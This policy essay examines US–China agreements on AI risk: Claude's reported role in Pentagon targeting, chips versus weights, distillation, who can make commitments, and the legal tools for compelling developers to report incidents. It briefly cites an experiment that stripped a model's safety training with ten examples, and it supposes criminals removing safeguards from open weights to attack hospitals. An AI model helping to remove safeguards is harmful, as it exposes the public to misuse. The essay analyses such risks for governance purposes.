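When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Olson (2026) pointed out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the same model helps people write marketing emails and dinner recipes. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

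Accounts of what Claude did there differ. The Next Web reports that the system used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that humans ran the targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described its role similarly in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* and added that Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. All three accounts could be right, because summaries of intelligence reports can help people choose targets.

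One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not "know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human made the final decision. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, which is reasonable, since a company that cannot see how the military used its model cannot confirm who made the decisions.

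Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on faulty intelligence, obsolete images and excessive use of Maven, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in September 2026 by Developpez.com's *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published the same month. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

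Iran has since accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military operations, as International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports. But Claude, a commercial product, also seems to have been used for intelligence work against American forces in the same war. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a user with links to Iran had Claude collect public data and draw up targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. Anthropic banned the account and informed government authorities.

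Chinese companies also sell dual-use services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a private firm in Hangzhou, uses AI to catalogue activity at American bases in the Middle East and to track naval movements from Western and Chinese data. A US official could easily assume that such a firm is part of Chinese intelligence, so a risk-reduction accord would need a way for the US to ask China whether it is.

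A Chinese official would struggle to judge the military importance of a new version of Claude, because it is sold to the general public and its weights would not reveal how the Pentagon uses it. A promise about military use, such as keeping humans in charge of targeting, avoids this problem because the Pentagon knows where it has installed the model, whereas a promise not to build "military AI" would be much harder to interpret.

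The Pentagon has insisted on deciding how to use the models it buys. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", while Amodei argued that Anthropic's restrictions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude.

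The Pentagon has full authority over its own networks, but it took about seven months to remove a single model, Claude, from them. It finished in early October, about two months late, because Claude was embedded in several systems, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported, citing the BBC. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. During the removal, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

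### Chips, weights and services

Governments have different powers over AI hardware, AI models and the services that companies sell using those models. The table separates model weights that developers keep private from those they release.

| | Can a government count it? | Can it recall it? | Can it switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Mostly | Only on its own territory | Yes, on its own territory |
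| Closed weights | With the developer's help | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy | Yes, through the developer |
| Open weights | No | No | No |
| Online services | With the provider's help | Yes | Yes, for one customer or for all |

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Nvidia dominates their design, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) But counting chips does not reveal their purpose, because the same data centre can train a shopping assistant and a targeting system on the same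 day.

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and nobody knows how many copies people hold. Smaller versions run on ordinary computers, where cloud providers can't monitor their use. Users can also remove the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They did this to both an open model and a closed one, which they altered through OpenAI's customization service. OpenAI could block this use of its service, but the open model's developer had no way to prevent such changes.

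Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. For comparison, open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E took 14 and 15 months to appear, according to Lamberth and Scharre, though that is a cruder measure than Raschka's.

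If the gap stays this small, an agreement that restrained only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months. That delay can still be useful, for instance to repair software before criminals have the tools to attack it. All these figures compare publicly available models, so they do not show how far ahead developers' unreleased models may be.

A service sold over the internet is the easiest of the three to stop, because a government with the right legal powers can order the provider to cut off a customer within minutes. The provider also sees activity that officials do not. Anthropic, for example, found weapons projects among its users in China, Russia and Yemen and passed on what it learned. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as good at spotting threats, but reports like these could clearly be useful in an incident channel.

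Blocking an account also has limits. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a phone surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working because it runs on local models.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own large models into small ones that perform nearly as well. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

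On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 12.1 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts reached the model through intermediaries.

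In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). They have a point, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, but those restrictions are contractual. The fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic reports are harder to defend.

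The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's counts cannot settle this because they measure how much the Chinese companies took, if the attributions are right, and not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

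A company can copy some of a model's abilities by buying enough of its answers. However large this effect is, it has no Cold War parallel, because buying a reactor's electricity did not let anyone copy the reactor. Neither export controls on chips nor keeping the weights secret stops this copying.

Distillation has also made it harder to tell which country's model a customer is using. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customer requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. One user, whom Anthropic believes to have ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage to what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi, but the footage went to Anthropic, an American company. If a similar request led to an incident, investigators could at first blame the wrong developer and country.

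### A harmful use of Chinese open weights

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model. Three months later, criminals in a third country remove its safeguards, run it on rented machines outside China, and use it to shut down hospital computers in several countries, including the United States. Neither the company nor any Chinese agency knew of the plan.

Beijing would probably learn of the attack from the news. A downloaded model does not have to send information back to its developer, so the hospitals and their governments would know first. If Beijing had promised to notify Washington of serious incidents, it could still pass on what it learned later, such as a weakness in the model that the company had noticed but not announced. It could also have given notice of the release in March, if the company had told the authorities about it. Klyman and Piliero, like Ruhl, suggest giving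 advance notice of large training runs.

Consultation would suffer much less. Chinese officials could put the company's engineers in touch with American investigators and share test results. They could also assure Washington that no Chinese agency had ordered the attack, the kind of message the Cold War accords were meant to carry. American officials might doubt that assurance, because anyone can download an open model, including a Chinese intelligence service trying to hide its role in an attack. But they would have the same doubts if the attackers had used an American model.

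Beijing could delay the company's next release or order it to cut off suspicious customers of its online service. But only the third country could arrest the attackers or seize their machines, and that country has no part in a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Withdrawing the model would achieve the least. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the country whose weapon was involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Beijing could order the company to take down its download page, and Washington might persuade Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to do the same. That would slow new users, but the attackers' copy and every modified version already in circulation would still work.

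Washington would be in the same position if the criminals had downloaded Amazon's Ergo. In both cases the government has to impose any restraints before the release, while one company still holds the only copies. This disadvantages other countries because, as Gomes argues, most of them cannot train advanced models and depend on open weights to run AI on their own terms. Gomes expects strict limits on access to push some users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored systems, unless someone offers them a supervised alternative.

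### How far chips make up for the loss

Openly released model weights cannot be recalled, but training the next frontier model still requires a very large data centre. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider training the best stage for controlling AI through hardware. They think such controls could work even if some chips leaked, because a violator would need thousands of them to gain much. The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster capacity, so an agreement between them to count chips could cover most of that capacity.

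AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison with uranium. It argues that the concentration of chip-making is temporary, since Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up, and that smuggling already undermines the controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The largest clusters of 2025 had more than 100,000, so supplying a secret cluster of that size would take many such networks. But a few thousand chips would be plenty for running and modifying a model that someone else had trained.

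A more serious objection is that chip controls weaken as AI development requires less computing power, even if nobody smuggles chips. The computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, according to Lamberth and Scharre. At that rate, a developer could match a result with one-sixteenth of the computing power after three years. Language models may not follow the same trend, but if they follow a similar one, an agreement that applied above a fixed amount of computing power would miss increasingly capable models each year. Lowering the threshold would subject many ordinary businesses to the agreement.

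AI Frontiers adds that open models may soon be good enough for most military and criminal purposes, in which case fewer governments would need large stocks of advanced chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro lends this argument some support, since it brought a Chinese company within three months of the best public models despite American export controls. Counting chips can still give the two governments early warning of unusually large training runs, but it offers much less protection against people who download the resulting models.

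## Who can make a commitment on AI

Before a government promises to count chips or warn of incidents, it needs the authority to make that promise and good advice on whether it can keep it. In 1971 that advice could come from the officers who guarded the warheads, but for frontier AI much of it has to come from the developers.

### Treaties, executive agreements, political commitments and company pledges

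| Form | Who may give it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The US president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification | The state, including later governments | Usually by notice, under its withdrawal clause |
| Executive agreement | The US president, sometimes with a vote of both houses of Congress | The state, as a treaty does | Usually by notice, under its own terms |
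| Political commitment | A leader, or an official who speaks for the government | Nobody in law | When a government stops keeping it |
| Company pledge | The company's management | At most the company | When management changes its policy |

US law distinguishes executive agreements from treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. An executive agreement therefore binds the United States internationally as much as a treaty that the Senate has approved.

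The four Cold War risk-reduction accords were executive agreements, so the Senate did not have to vote on them. But SALT I went to Congress because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 barred presidents from agreeing to limit American forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Trump could therefore make the incident channel legally binding with his signature alone, but he would need Congress for a cap on the Pentagon's AI weapons. The 1961 law probably would not cover a cap on commercial models, since a chatbot is not an armament, but Trump would need some other power to make developers obey it.

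The arrangement of September 2026 looks like a political commitment. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American version appeared in a White House fact sheet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. An informal document can still create legal duties. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain. But nobody has reported signatures on the AI texts, and two separately worded statements are weak evidence that either government meant to bind itself legally.

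The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons is also a political commitment. Brookings points out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Governments can easily make such promises because they already intend to do what they promise. For the same reason, the Lima understanding is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit it disliked.

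Political commitments are also easy to abandon. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration had treated as a political commitment, by announcing in May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing. By contrast, he had to give Russia six months' notice to leave the INF Treaty.

A company can quickly withdraw a safety pledge. The US Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for breaking their published privacy promises, arguing that this deceived customers, and it might treat a broken safety pledge the same way. But that would not stop a company from openly dropping the pledge before breaking it.

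### Why developers cannot sign but have to be asked

Only states and international organisations can conclude treaties. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the company's 1933 concession was also a treaty between the two states. The Court ruled in 1952 that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

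A deal between OpenAI and the Chinese government could not commit the United States to anything. OpenAI would also have to consider the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for Americans to negotiate with a foreign government about its disputes with the United States without authorization. Nobody has ever been convicted under the act, so it may discourage such a deal but is unlikely to prevent one.

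The negotiators still need the developers' advice because, as Asia Society observes, the expertise in building and testing frontier models rests with small teams at the leading companies. If the US government wanted to promise a warning within an hour whenever a model broke out of its test environment, only the developers could say how long their monitoring takes to detect a breakout, how often it raises false alarms, and whether engineers could work out in an hour what the model had done. Without that advice, a diplomat might promise a warning that no American company could deliver.

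Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in 1958, when they wanted to know whether they could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 stations would be enough. New data from underground explosions soon made the Americans doubt this, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Unlike the scientists at Geneva, who had no products to sell, AI developers would be advising on rules for their own business. A developer might call a test impracticable because it was expensive, or easy because its rivals would find it harder.

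Developers also make decisions that diplomats would once have made. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. According to Brookings, Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government did not restrict foreign access to Mythos until June. Before then, an American negotiator who wanted to let Chinese experts examine the model would have needed Amodei's consent.

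### The delegations of 2026

Trade negotiators lead the dialogue on both sides. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation at the New York session and Bessent as head of the American one, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

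AI shared the agenda with trade and rare earths. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote a senior official who explained Bessent's role by calling him and Greer "the point guys on China". By that account, Bessent leads because he handles China. He has also taken an interest in AI, and Curi and Caputo's sources say the private sector trusts him.

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who understand frontier models have little power and those with power cannot evaluate the models. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. The government's largest group of testing experts is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has voluntary arrangements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and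 xAI, but it cannot hold back a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Washington will struggle to find negotiators who know the subject if it rules out people who have worked at leading developers.

He Lifeng has a similar problem. He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China approves AI services for public release, and the military has its own chain of command. Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. But he sits on the Politburo, and his network has influence in the state planning agency, so he is better placed to make a commitment than a diplomat would be.

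At the 2024 Geneva meeting, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led for China, supported by the country's science, planning, internet and industry agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In July 2026 Beijing expected to spend a month choosing which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. China's trade negotiator ultimately led the delegation, and Xinhua's account of the day contains only one sentence on AI.

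No published account of the New York session lists an AI company among the participants. Bessent said in May that Washington's separate consultations with American developers are voluntary. The consultations with Google and OpenAI extend to release schedules, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

The White House listed sixteen business leaders for Trump's trip to Beijing that month, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, joined during a fuel stop in Alaska. But being invited to travel with the president did not authorize them to negotiate, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China conflicts with Anthropic's interest in keeping China from getting them. The Chinese government has disclosed even less about how it consults its own companies.

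Some American companies want more from the talks than either government does, although Kissinger and Allison had expected the recklessness to come from competing companies. Curi and Caputo report that AI chief executives were calling for US–China coordination on safety standards, while the Trump administration had flatly rejected industry calls to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry also objected to those calls and warned against "fear-mongering". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Stan reports that after the summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

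### Pledges in Seoul, China and Paris

Companies can make promises without waiting for either government. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a framework for staying below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

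Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been uneven. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, identifies twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests (Time, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*). Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute is hard to settle because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing such details and there is no body to interpret it.

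In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This decision is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise to hold back any model it cannot make safe enough. Critics cited the decision in a statement described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

The Seoul commitments are the closest thing to a joint pledge by American and Chinese AI companies, but the companies made their promises to the public and have no obligations to one another. They would also find it hard to work together. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. An American developer that wanted to help Zhipu write a safety framework would first need legal advice.

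In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) points out how much they resemble the Seoul text in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can do. They did not promise to stop if a risk became intolerable. Government ministries helped to found the organiser, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, so the pledge probably also reflects what officials wanted.

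DeepSeek's record since signing is mixed. It released R1 a few weeks later with hardly any published safety testing. A detailed safety evaluation came out eight months after the release, in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model.

Six countries and ten companies signed the most recent pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

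It is too early to judge compliance with the Paris Call, and doing so may remain difficult because the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its promise of shared alerts overlaps with the US–China incident channel, but the two governments that need the channel are not part of the Call. OpenAI could therefore warn Paris about an incident under the Call while American officials were still deciding whether to tell Beijing through the channel.

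### Agreements between rival companies

Two rival developers might be willing to promise each other more than they would promise the public. Each could agree to delay its next training run until both had finished certain tests, so neither would fall behind the other. In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits.

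A safety motive is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and companies cannot defend themselves by trying to prove otherwise.

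Regulators have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

Companies can cooperate more freely on matters that do not affect how much they produce or when. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats, if done properly, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Anthropic is already using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share with other developers its methods for catching dangerous nuclear questions. Sharing a warning about a flaw in a model is probably legally safe too, but agreeing on a release date probably is not.

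On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements alone look like a weak basis for the case. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not prove one. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Court has also protected companies that jointly lobby for a law. The suit would become more serious if the plaintiffs found private messages in which executives coordinated their training schedules.

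Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because their companies can exchange test results now, but a joint pause would be very risky without legal protection. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies exchange test results, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

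Congress has given companies protection from antitrust claims before. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave them a defence if they joined a voluntary agreement under government supervision, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment.

A pact between, say, OpenAI and DeepSeek would need an exemption from Chinese antitrust law as well as an American waiver. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new products, although it allows exemptions in the public interest. Both governments would have to approve the pact, and in that case they might as well make the agreement themselves. American and Chinese companies would also have to trust each other, which is unlikely while Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using fake accounts to copy its models.

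### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1 and meetings of private experts Track 2. Track 1.5 meetings include both officials and private experts. AI was on the agenda at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 that included Chinese officials, think tanks and the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 to discuss AI safety, the Financial Times reported in *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* (2024). The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The large Chinese companies did not attend, so the meetings did not bring together the people who would have to carry out a commitment in each country.

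The best argument for contact between experts comes from permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier contact between experts with making this possible, and argues that its absence impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The comparison covers only a few countries, and Washington had other reasons for caution with Pakistan, including officials' fear that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

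RAND sees the same danger in AI, where a test that measures how well a model can attack computer networks can also help a developer train a model to attack them better. RAND therefore suggests that experts start with risk management and incident reporting. China has useful experience with incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.

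Experts could help by drafting definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Quartz that he expected the first official meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Researchers could draft that definition, and another for a serious incident, without seeking either president's approval. For military AI, a Tsinghua University commentary similarly recommends that scholars and retired officers help identify limits that both sides could accept. It describes a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic.

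Scientists meeting at conferences cannot grant access to AI models or promise that a government will act on a warning. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed statements with Western colleagues on limits that AI should not cross, but neither has formal authority to negotiate. American officials, including those at CAISI, have so far had little serious contact with this group of Chinese researchers.

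## How Washington could make its developers comply

If the United States promised to warn Beijing of AI incidents, it would need a way to make private developers report them. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did not raise this problem, because President Nixon could order the air force to report an accident with a warhead. A president cannot simply order Anthropic to report an accident with a model. The government needs an implementing law, which turns its international promise into a domestic legal duty on companies and individuals. Without one, it has to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, or on the companies' goodwill.

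### What an international agreement does in American law

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land". Since 1829, however, the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which judges apply directly, from non-self-executing ones, which judges cannot enforce until Congress passes a law. Which kind a treaty is usually depends on its wording. Judges can directly apply a treaty that allows foreigners to inherit land, for example, but they cannot enforce a promise between two governments to act later against a private person.

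*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three, holding that the American promise to obey the international court was not self-executing and that the president could not turn it into domestic law with a memorandum. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the United States broke an obligation that no one in the case disputed.

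An accord on AI incidents would probably require "each side" to notify the other, which commits only the governments. Even if the Senate had approved the accord, a court would be unlikely to read those words as requiring OpenAI to report to anyone. Washington could then be obliged to warn Beijing about an incident without having the legal power to obtain the facts.

An executive agreement is even less likely to bind a company, although there are exceptions. To end the hostage crisis with Iran in 1981, President Carter agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, largely because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. In 2003 the Court also let executive agreements with European governments override a California law that required insurers to disclose old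 policies. Presidents have thus used executive agreements to remove companies' lawsuits from US courts or free companies from a state law, which is easier than creating a new duty to report. The September 2026 arrangement is probably only a political commitment, so it adds nothing to the president's powers over developers.

Congress could pass a law implementing the agreement, though courts may read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with a chemical weapons statute in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

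### Export controls

Export controls are the most forceful power Washington has used on a frontier developer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable entirely, as Brookings recounts. American customers lost access too, perhaps because an online service cannot easily tell who is a foreigner. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users.

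Export controls also give the government leverage because they can disrupt even a laboratory that sells nothing abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as an export. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against developers that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

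This threat is limited because officials must learn of an incident before they can punish a company for hiding it. Licences would work better because the government could let a developer serve foreign customers only if it reports incidents within a fixed time. But export rules generally do not cover software that is already freely available. When the Biden administration brought the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later.

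### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government two powers it could use directly on AI developers. One lets it require a company to fill government orders before other business. The government could use this power to secure computing time for an urgent safety test. However, Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not normally supply, and a developer might argue that a specially altered model fits that description.

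The other power, Section 705, is closer to what the incident channel requires. It has allowed the president to demand information from companies to study the industries that national defence depends on. President Biden relied on it for the 2023 order that made developers report large training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never completed it.

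Critics argued that Congress meant Section 705 of the Defense Production Act for industrial surveys, not for permanent supervision of AI safety. The maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine or a year in prison is also light for large AI companies. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years, so Washington would be unwise to rely on it for a lasting promise to Beijing.

### Federal contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

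Washington can write duties into its contracts to buy AI models. Defence contractors already have to report cyberattacks on certain systems within 72 hours, and the Pentagon could set the same deadline for reporting a model that escapes its controls. But a developer could avoid the clause by declining government business. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the government may not use its funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

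The Pentagon tested its power as a buyer in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use of Claude. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was too dangerous to use. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using it.

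The contract was worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. The company could afford to lose the contract, but the supply-chain label was more dangerous because other customers also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The military continued to phase out Claude.

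So the government hurt a developer and inconvenienced its own forces without getting what it wanted. The June export order got a result within days. But the government was asking for different things in the two cases. Anthropic had made its limits on military use a matter of public principle, whereas it had no such objection to reporting incidents, which it did voluntarily in October. Companies would probably resist a reporting duty much less than giving up control over how customers use their models.

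### The executive order, the accord and the October demand

Executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind a company only if a statute already gives the president that power. According to Brookings, Trump's 2026 order on frontier models sets up a framework for developers and the government to work together on the risks of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently the former CAISI under a new name, test models before release. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, describes the order as voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part.

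*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court is likely to enforce it.

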